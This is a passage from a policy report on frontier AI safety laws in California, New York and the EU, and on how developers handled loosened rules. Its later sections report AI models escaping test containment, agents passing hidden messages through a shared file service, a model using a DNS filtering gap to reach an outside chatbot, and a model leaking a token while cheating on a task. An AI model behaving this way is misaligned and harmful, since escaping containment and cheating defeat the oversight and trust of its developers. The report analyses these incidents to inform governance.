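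The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. But the company decides most of what the framework contains. It must describe its approach to thresholds, but it can choose where to set them. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, but could probably comply by describing a very small role for them. The law does not require anyone to delay a release. If a company promises a delay in its framework, it can be fined for breaking that promise. This makes the promise more credible, but also gives the company a reason to word it loosely.

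Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. The final law does not require these audits. A later California Legislature analysis lists other concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries.

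### New York's RAISE Act

New York lifted one requirement on frontier developers before it took effect. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original text with a version that is modelled on California's law and omits the ban.

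The amended law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers the same companies as SB 53 if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York. It is stricter in a few ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

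A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can add rules, including reporting duties, so the state could tighten the requirements without passing another law. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Chip Dispatch article also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, that starts in 2027.

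A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies can use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

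The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to writing a framework and to sending the European Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. They also commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which can require them to delay it. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

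OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it, or later leaves it, must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
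| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

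For a big company, the maximum EU fine is far larger than the American state penalties. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion would lose €50 million by holding back a model for two weeks, as its framework requires. The maximum EU fine would be €600 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of receiving it would justify the delay. A state penalty of $1 million or $3 million would not, even if it were certain, unless a court counted many separate violations. The American laws probably depend more on embarrassment and on employees speaking up than on fines.

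### What the laws added

Before the state laws, leading developers were already setting thresholds, testing models and publishing results. The laws also required developers to report incidents and internal risks to a public office and to explain changes to their frameworks, and they added penalties for not following those frameworks. California also added protection for employees. The Federal Trade Commission could already act against a company that deceived consumers with a published promise, so the penalties were not wholly new.

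This history makes the retention share a poor measure here. Suppose nine of ten large developers published a framework before a law required it, all ten did under the law, and nine still did after its repeal. The share would be 0, although only one company had stopped. The share would also be 0 if none of the ten had sent confidential incident reports to the state before the law, all did under it, and none did after its repeal, but in that case all ten would have stopped.

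### Preemption in Congress

Congress could displace both state laws at once, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. SB 53 has a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but the clause changes little.

Several attempts to preempt state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. By that November, Republicans were seeking support for new wording (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal on 4 June 2026. Their draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*).

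The draft would also add a federal requirement for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither state law requires audits, so these companies might face closer checks after losing their state duties than before. House Democrats nevertheless rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

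A three-year limit on preemption would also affect what companies do before it expires. In the earlier example of a firm waiting two years to see whether a rule would return, it was worth keeping the practice if the chance of return was at least 30%. With a three-year wait, that threshold would rise to 45%. State duties would presumably return when the preemption expired unless Congress extended it or passed something else, so many companies might reasonably expect to need the practice again.

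Those who want state rules displaced argue that a developer builds a model once and sells it everywhere, so separate state rules add cost without much safety. They also object to the largest states in effect making policy for the whole country, and worry that American companies will fall behind Chinese ones. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light federal rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

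The complaint about conflicting rules is currently fairly weak for frontier safety. California and New York cover the same companies and require almost the same framework, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident will normally meet California's too. The complaint would become much stronger if New York and other states began licensing auditors, because a company might then have to pay for several audits of the same model.

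MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that similar laws in two major states could be harder to preempt. That seems plausible, since opponents can't point to a conflict between them. But the similarity would also make it easier for Congress to copy their text into a federal standard.

Defenders of the state laws reply that no comprehensive federal law exists to replace them. If Congress removes state duties without adding its own, developers go back to the voluntary reporting that both legislatures found inadequate. This argument is weaker against a proposal like Obernolte and Trahan's, which included federal audits. The dispute over that proposal is whether the audits would be worth more than the state rules they might replace, with their public frameworks, incident reports and enforcement.

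The November 2026 elections have made a plain moratorium less likely. Londono writes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but that a bill would have to survive a veto from President Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow. In early December, both state laws were still on the books.

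### Executive orders and lawsuits

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, on grounds such as unconstitutional interference with trade between states. California stood to be affected most because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

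An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested federal moves to preempt state AI laws, argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That is a little too strong for agencies, because a valid federal regulation can override state law. But an agency needs authority from Congress to issue one, and no existing statute clearly grants that authority over frontier models.

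The best-known court fight is over Colorado's AI law, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A ruling on that law would not settle whether a state can make a developer publish a safety framework. A developer challenging SB 53 might argue that the duty to publish violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Even if a court agreed, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the law provides that striking down one part leaves the others in force. The RAISE Act also provides this.

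There are also less visible ways to lift these duties. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a federal agency could exempt one company from part of the law through the terms of a contract. In both California and New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework, so an attorney general who lost interest could end enforcement without a vote. New York's new unit makes that unlikely there for now.

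### Delay and enforcement in Europe

Weakening the AI Act would normally require the Commission to propose an amendment and the European Parliament and the member states to agree to it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal did not postpone the duties of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines.

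The first test arose from events that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both developers requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

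It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The developers meant to keep these tests in closed environments, but the models reached real companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have contested the Act's reach over such cases. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

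The American laws cover internal use more explicitly, because they require a developer's framework to address the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. But a break-in like these would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, because the definitions there mostly require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If the Commission also concludes that the research exemption applies, developers would have no clear duty under any of the three laws to report a similar break-in.

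## What AI companies did when rules and pledges were loosened

The California and EU duties are still in force, so nobody has yet seen what developers do when one of them ends. The closest case is a federal reporting duty that President Trump revoked in January 2025. There is more evidence about voluntary promises. Companies can weaken these on their own, usually without being fined, so their record on promises gives some idea of which practices they would keep if the law stopped requiring them.

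### The revoked executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make developers report on their most powerful models. According to ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the reports would cover plans to train such models, plans to acquire large computing clusters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. Another order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had made under Biden's order.

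It is unclear how much of a requirement there was to lift. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to set up the reporting, but it had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order, according to *United States*, a note from the law firm Baker McKenzie. The White House had said in January 2024 that the department was already using emergency powers to compel some reports. So developers had probably reported something, but the regular system never started, much like the federal ergonomics standard of 2001.

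AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* says that the reporting requirements lapsed. Developers could still have sent the same information voluntarily, but the reports went to the government and not to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether any did. There was also little time to find out, because the EU's duties for the most capable models began just over six months after the revocation. A developer that kept its internal reporting going through the spring of 2025 may have been preparing for those duties.

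### Testing by the government

Government testing of models continued, but it had never depended on the reporting duty. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. In the week of the revocation, ARI warned that eliminating the institute, the main federal body for testing frontier models, would leave a vacuum. The administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new priorities.

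On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of companies with such agreements from two to five. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Developers may also hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its filters.

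The two older agreements survived, but CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. A count of agreements would show that all of them persisted, but not whether the government still tests for the same dangers, how long it has to test each model, or whether a company has ever changed a release because of the results.

More companies may have signed partly because they expected new laws. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering stricter oversight, possibly including government clearance of new models before release. A company that already lets officials test its models can argue more credibly that it doesn't need a compulsory system. But the negotiations must have begun before those reports appeared, and a company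 might also cooperate because it wants to sell to the government. Testing also places little burden on the developer, as long as the agreement doesn't let the government stop a release.

### How well companies kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to fulfil these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The other ten averaged 40.7%.

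The study appeared in August 2025, seven months after the administration that had collected the promises left office. It scored companies only once, so the low scores are not enough to establish that companies had lost interest. A company that scored 30% may have dropped half of what it was doing in 2024, or may never have done more. The scores also depend on public information, so a company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose it would score the same as one that had done nothing. The gap between forum members and other companies partly reflects their size, and probably also how many people each company employs to write about safety.

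The study's criticism of how the pledges were designed holds up better. Companies made the pledges to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or report progress publicly, and many were worded too vaguely to establish what would count as keeping them. Customers therefore had no good way to learn that a company had broken a pledge.

The promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit were somewhat more specific, since each company was to publish a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

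These scores measure the content of the frameworks, not the companies' behavior, so they can't be compared with the White House scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation, but they also found that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept a vague commitment. This also makes it hard to measure later whether safety practices have persisted. If a company promises "appropriate" testing in its framework, it can cut its tests by half without breaking the promise, and a researcher who compares documents from before and after the cut will see no change.

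Every practice counted in the 54% figure was already in at least one competitor's framework, so a company scoring 18% can't easily argue that the practices it lacked were impossible. It could still argue that they were too expensive for a smaller firm, or that its models were not capable enough to need them.

The companies' own progress reports are of limited use here. On 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after the revocation, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its promises from the Seoul summit and an earlier one at Bletchley in England, and said it remained committed to them. The change of government had evidently not made the company want to disown them publicly. But OpenAI wrote the update for another summit in Paris, where governments and campaigners would be asking about those promises.

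### Promises that depend on rivals

The first three safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Since then, companies have loosened such promises mainly by making them depend on what competitors do.

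OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the revision also said OpenAI might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would announce any adjustment publicly and would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

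There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Suppose a filter on one company's model turns away 100 people a year who want help with a serious crime. If a rival then offers an equally capable model without a filter, and 80 of those people use it instead, the first company's filter stops only 20 people but costs the same to run. The company may also be losing ordinary customers whose harmless requests the filter blocks by mistake.

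But if every framework had this clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest. If five companies each promise a safeguard unless a rival goes without it, one defection releases the other four. The filter in the example was also still stopping 20 people. And the company that wants to be released from its promise will usually be the one judging whether the rival's model is as dangerous and its protections weaker.

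Other developers have written similar escape clauses into their safety policies. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, published the same month, applied its strictest threshold to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could fall below the threshold because another tool already offered the same help. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

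In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training, regardless of what others did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Its stated reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

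This resembles the strategy professors' argument about competition and environmental rules, and it came from a company that had promoted itself as the careful one. California's law was already in force, but it required Anthropic only to publish and explain the change. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, which might lose a developer its place in the market, and added reports, which take some staff time.

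Some revisions expanded safety policies rather than loosening them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version added the risk of models that manipulate people on a large scale. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and missed its own three-month deadline for a final version, but published one that August. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might pose a "high" risk and was setting up an advisory group of experienced security specialists, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). Companies seem more willing to add to the dangers they look for than to commit to stopping when they find one.

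### A separate framework for the law

OpenAI has since made it easier to see which of its practices it ties to legal duties. On 28 May 2026, it published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

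OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, where the risk is that a model could evade human oversight, some models it uses internally. OpenAI expects to update the document as its own processes and "regulatory requirements" change. If California repealed its law, OpenAI could therefore shorten this framework without going back on what it said. OpenAI's older framework would remain only as long as the company wanted to keep it.

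Having two documents might also let OpenAI avoid a state penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one, if a court treated only the newer one as the framework that California's law requires. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and the simpler explanation is that lawyers and regulators wanted a document organised around the legal duties. Whatever the reason, the state could be left unable to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise to delay a dangerous model.

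### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The strongest evidence that a developer will accept costly delays without a clear legal duty comes from OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes staff trials of a model built to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored access for limited use.

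The Hugging Face breach happened the same month. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, agents in a cybersecurity test wrote files to an internal service that stored software components. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they used the files to leave each other messages. They also reached the internet through the same service.

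OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the breach and early signs that a coming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did reach that threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

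These decisions followed the Preparedness Framework only in part. The framework required safeguards during development for a Critical model, so OpenAI had promised the stricter controls on Astra in advance. But OpenAI said it also needed a broader approach than the framework offered. The breach had exposed a gap in its monitoring, which had focused on the training runs and internal uses that OpenAI thought most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

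Closing that gap is expensive. OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If those models cost $100 million a year to run, monitoring adds about $20 million every year. Moving research onto isolated machines is closer to a one-time cost, although OpenAI has to keep testing the barriers. OpenAI said that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total.

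Another escape tested the new system on 20 September. A research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

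OpenAI's August document said staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. If this alert was of that kind, staff missed the standard by about two hours, only a month after OpenAI published it. An outsider reading the document would have thought the practice was in place. The failure is known because OpenAI published an account of the incident.

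OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with changes. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to the tasks users authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

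OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day of the Reuters report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company handles models in research, in use by staff and after release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model now has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and that a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September the model had kept running mainly because the automatic shutdown failed and nobody stopped it sooner, so the 35-second cutoff will help only if someone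 gives the order promptly.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

Incidents came before each of these steps, and they probably mattered most. Unlike many safety failures, they also harmed the firm responsible. The agents in July broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and TechSpot reports that another internal model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. A company has its own reasons to contain a model that damages its systems, so B in the decision rule is large for this kind of containment even without a regulator. B may be much smaller for a filter that stops a customer from using a model to harm somebody else.

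Customers had similar reasons to care about the shelved model. A business that lets an agent send email or spend money wants it to keep to the task, so a tendency to exceed its instructions is a defect in the product as well as a danger to the public. The shelving is therefore weaker evidence of how companies handle dangers that customers don't notice. It was still a costly decision, made while rivals were releasing their own models, and is hard to reconcile with the view that competitive pressure always overrides safety.

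Legal pressure was increasing at the same time. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and the European Commission had just gained its power to fine developers. In its documents, OpenAI gave safety reasons for the pauses and did not mention fines, but a company under investigation would be unlikely to say it was slowing down to impress investigators. No law clearly required the pauses, but they happened while governments were adding rules, so they don't show how OpenAI would have responded to the same incidents after a repeal.

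Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to impose security requirements on all frontier developers and to help them coordinate the pace of development. A company that has just paid for expensive controls benefits if its competitors have to pay for them too, but it may also believe what it says about the danger. Either motive fits the idea that companies keep expensive practices more easily when their competitors must follow them too.

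Companies that coordinate without a government take a legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel. Richard Holden suggests replacing a lifted rule with an industry standard, which could face the same objection if it included an agreement to delay new models.

The pauses were also short. The August pause lasted two weeks and covered one kind of training on certain models, and the September one lasted about eleven days. OpenAI decided when to end each. By early December, its tighter controls had been in place for only a few months, which is too little time to know whether it will keep them once the incidents are no longer in the news.

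### Three dismissals

In-house specialists are supposed to be one reason that safety practices last, so their job security matters. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

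*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also did not link the dismissals to its dealings with METR.

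Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

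Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to protect an executive's email or details of an unreleased model, and it may be unable to publicly discuss an employee's conduct. It could also use a real but minor breach of policy to remove people who had become inconvenient. The three cases may have different explanations, since the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard have little in common.

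Even on OpenAI's account, the case shows how quickly a company can remove someone who deals with outsiders on its safety work. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out after a single meeting. The compliance officers that Smith describes at American banks have more protection, because a bank that fired its main contact with the Federal Reserve could expect questions from a regulator that can restrict its business. METR had no such power over OpenAI, and California's protection for employees who go to the authorities may not cover conversations with a private evaluator.

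The three dismissals are not good evidence that safety staff in general had lost influence. OpenAI had halted its most important training runs that same month, which suggests that someone at the company was winning arguments about safety. But the letter said that the way OpenAI had handled and communicated the dismissals was discouraging others from speaking openly. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI lets any employee propose that it disclose an incident, and such an arrangement would be less useful if employees were afraid to speak up.

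The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. In November, OpenAI still listed outside testing among the steps before releasing its most capable models. Testing a finished model requires much less access than investigating an incident from inside the company, so OpenAI could keep that promise and still let outsiders see less than METR saw in August.

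## What the cases predict for each part of an AI safety framework

Nobody has yet seen how a developer responds when a frontier AI law ends, so any forecast has to rely on evidence from other industries. There, whether a practice outlived its rule seemed to depend mostly on how much it cost to maintain, whether outsiders could see it, whether anyone outside the firm pressed for it, and whether it needed help from the state. The parts of an AI safety framework differ in all these respects, so if AI developers behave like other firms, only some parts should outlast the laws.

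This argument could be wrong if the four features do not explain the older cases, if the parts of a framework differ less than they seem to, or if AI developers do not behave like other firms.

### Do the four features explain the older cases?

Running cost is the explanation with the most evidence, mainly from British family doctors after they lost their payments. But it doesn't explain why machine guards in American factories lapsed more often than training did.

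The effects of visibility and outside pressure are hard to separate, but the British audits help. Anyone could see whether a company still had an audit, yet many newly exempt companies dropped theirs. Visibility evidently doesn't protect a practice if few outsiders care about it.

The evidence on government help comes from one case, the loss of watchlist checks at chemical plants, but that may be enough when a practice can't work without the government.

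The four features do not include how much a practice is worth to the firm itself. The Indian textile plants all kept up their preventive maintenance, which no outsider had asked for. This matters for AI developers because some of their precautions, such as guarding a model's weights, also protect their own property.

These features are also easy to fit to a case once its outcome is known, which is a good reason to write down predictions about AI before any of the laws end.

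### How the parts of a framework differ

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it kept some parts and dropped or weakened others. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put its current safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, in place at "reasonable costs". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. But it dropped its promise to pause and turned one of the stricter levels of weight security into a recommendation for the whole industry. For the strictest level, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called it "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

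So Anthropic kept the commitments it could sustain on its own and gave up those that depended on its rivals or the state. This fits the argument, but it can't confirm the ratings below, because they already reflect it.

The predictions assume that California, New York and the EU all lift their requirements and that nothing replaces them. This is harsher than the likely outcome. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

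If only the state laws ended, the EU would still require frameworks and model reports. But the EU's code does not require companies to publish them in full, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out. The public versions would then have less legal support than the confidential ones.

All the ratings are judgements, and another informed reader could reasonably move many of them up or down a step.

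| Part of the framework | Running cost | Visibility | Outside pressure | Need for state help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published document | Low | High | Medium | None |
| Dangerous-capability tests | High | Medium | Medium | Some |
| Outside testing | Medium | Medium | Medium | Some |
| Model reports | Medium | High | Medium | None |
| Incident reporting to the state | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Weight security | High | Low | Medium | Low against criminals, high against hostile states |
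| Whistleblower channels | Low | Low | Medium, mainly from staff | High for legal protection |
| Deployment safeguards | Medium | Medium | High if customers are at risk, otherwise low | Low |
| Promises to delay or halt | High | High for the promise, low for whether the company keeps it | Low | High, because rivals need binding too |

Outsiders can more easily see that a published document still exists than whether the company follows it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

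In the next table, non-enforcement means that the laws stay in force but the authorities announce that they won't act on them.

| Part of the framework | After repeal | Under non-enforcement | What would prove the repeal prediction wrong within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published document | Stays, with looser promises | Stays, largely unchanged | Two large developers withdraw theirs |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Continue, but cover fewer dangers | Same, but more slowly | Most developers test each major model for at least as many dangers as before |
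| Outside testing | Continues, with less access and time | Much the same as after repeal | Testers at most developers report at least as much access and time as before |
| Model reports | Continue for major releases; reports to the state on internal use stop | Continue, with less detail | Two developers release leading models without a report |
| Incident reporting to the state | Mostly stops | Clear cases still go in, borderline ones don't | A public body confirms that most developers still send it reports |
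| Weight security | Current protection stays, but progress slows | Same | A reviewer or employee credibly reports that a developer has dropped a major control |
| Whistleblower channels | Stay, but fewer employees use them | Stay, with a smaller fall in use | Most developers write the lost legal protections into employment contracts |
| Deployment safeguards | Stay for known dangers, but arrive late for new ones | Stay | Two developers remove biological-weapons filters from their leading models |
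| Promises to delay or halt | Those that remain come to depend on rivals | The wording stays, but companies use the exceptions | A developer holds back a finished model for a month over a danger its customers don't face, while a rival sells a similar one |

The predictions in the non-enforcement column would be wrong if two large developers withdrew their frameworks, or stopped reporting even clear incidents, within a year of an announcement of non-enforcement. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law covers only about five to eight companies, so two would be a large share of the industry.

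Weaker commitments after a repeal would not by themselves show that the repeal caused the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed or moved out of the framework. The share was 78% in revisions before California's law took effect and 72% in later ones. A similar share in the year after a repeal would therefore be in line with past revisions.

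Zhu's figures are also limited because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added.

### Weight security, which should mostly last

Protecting a model's weights is expensive because a developer has to pay security staff and monitor its networks. It also slows research, since fewer people can reach the model directly. Outsiders can see little of this work. Based on running cost and visibility alone, weight security looks likely to lapse once it is no longer required, much like alarm monitoring at a chemical plant.

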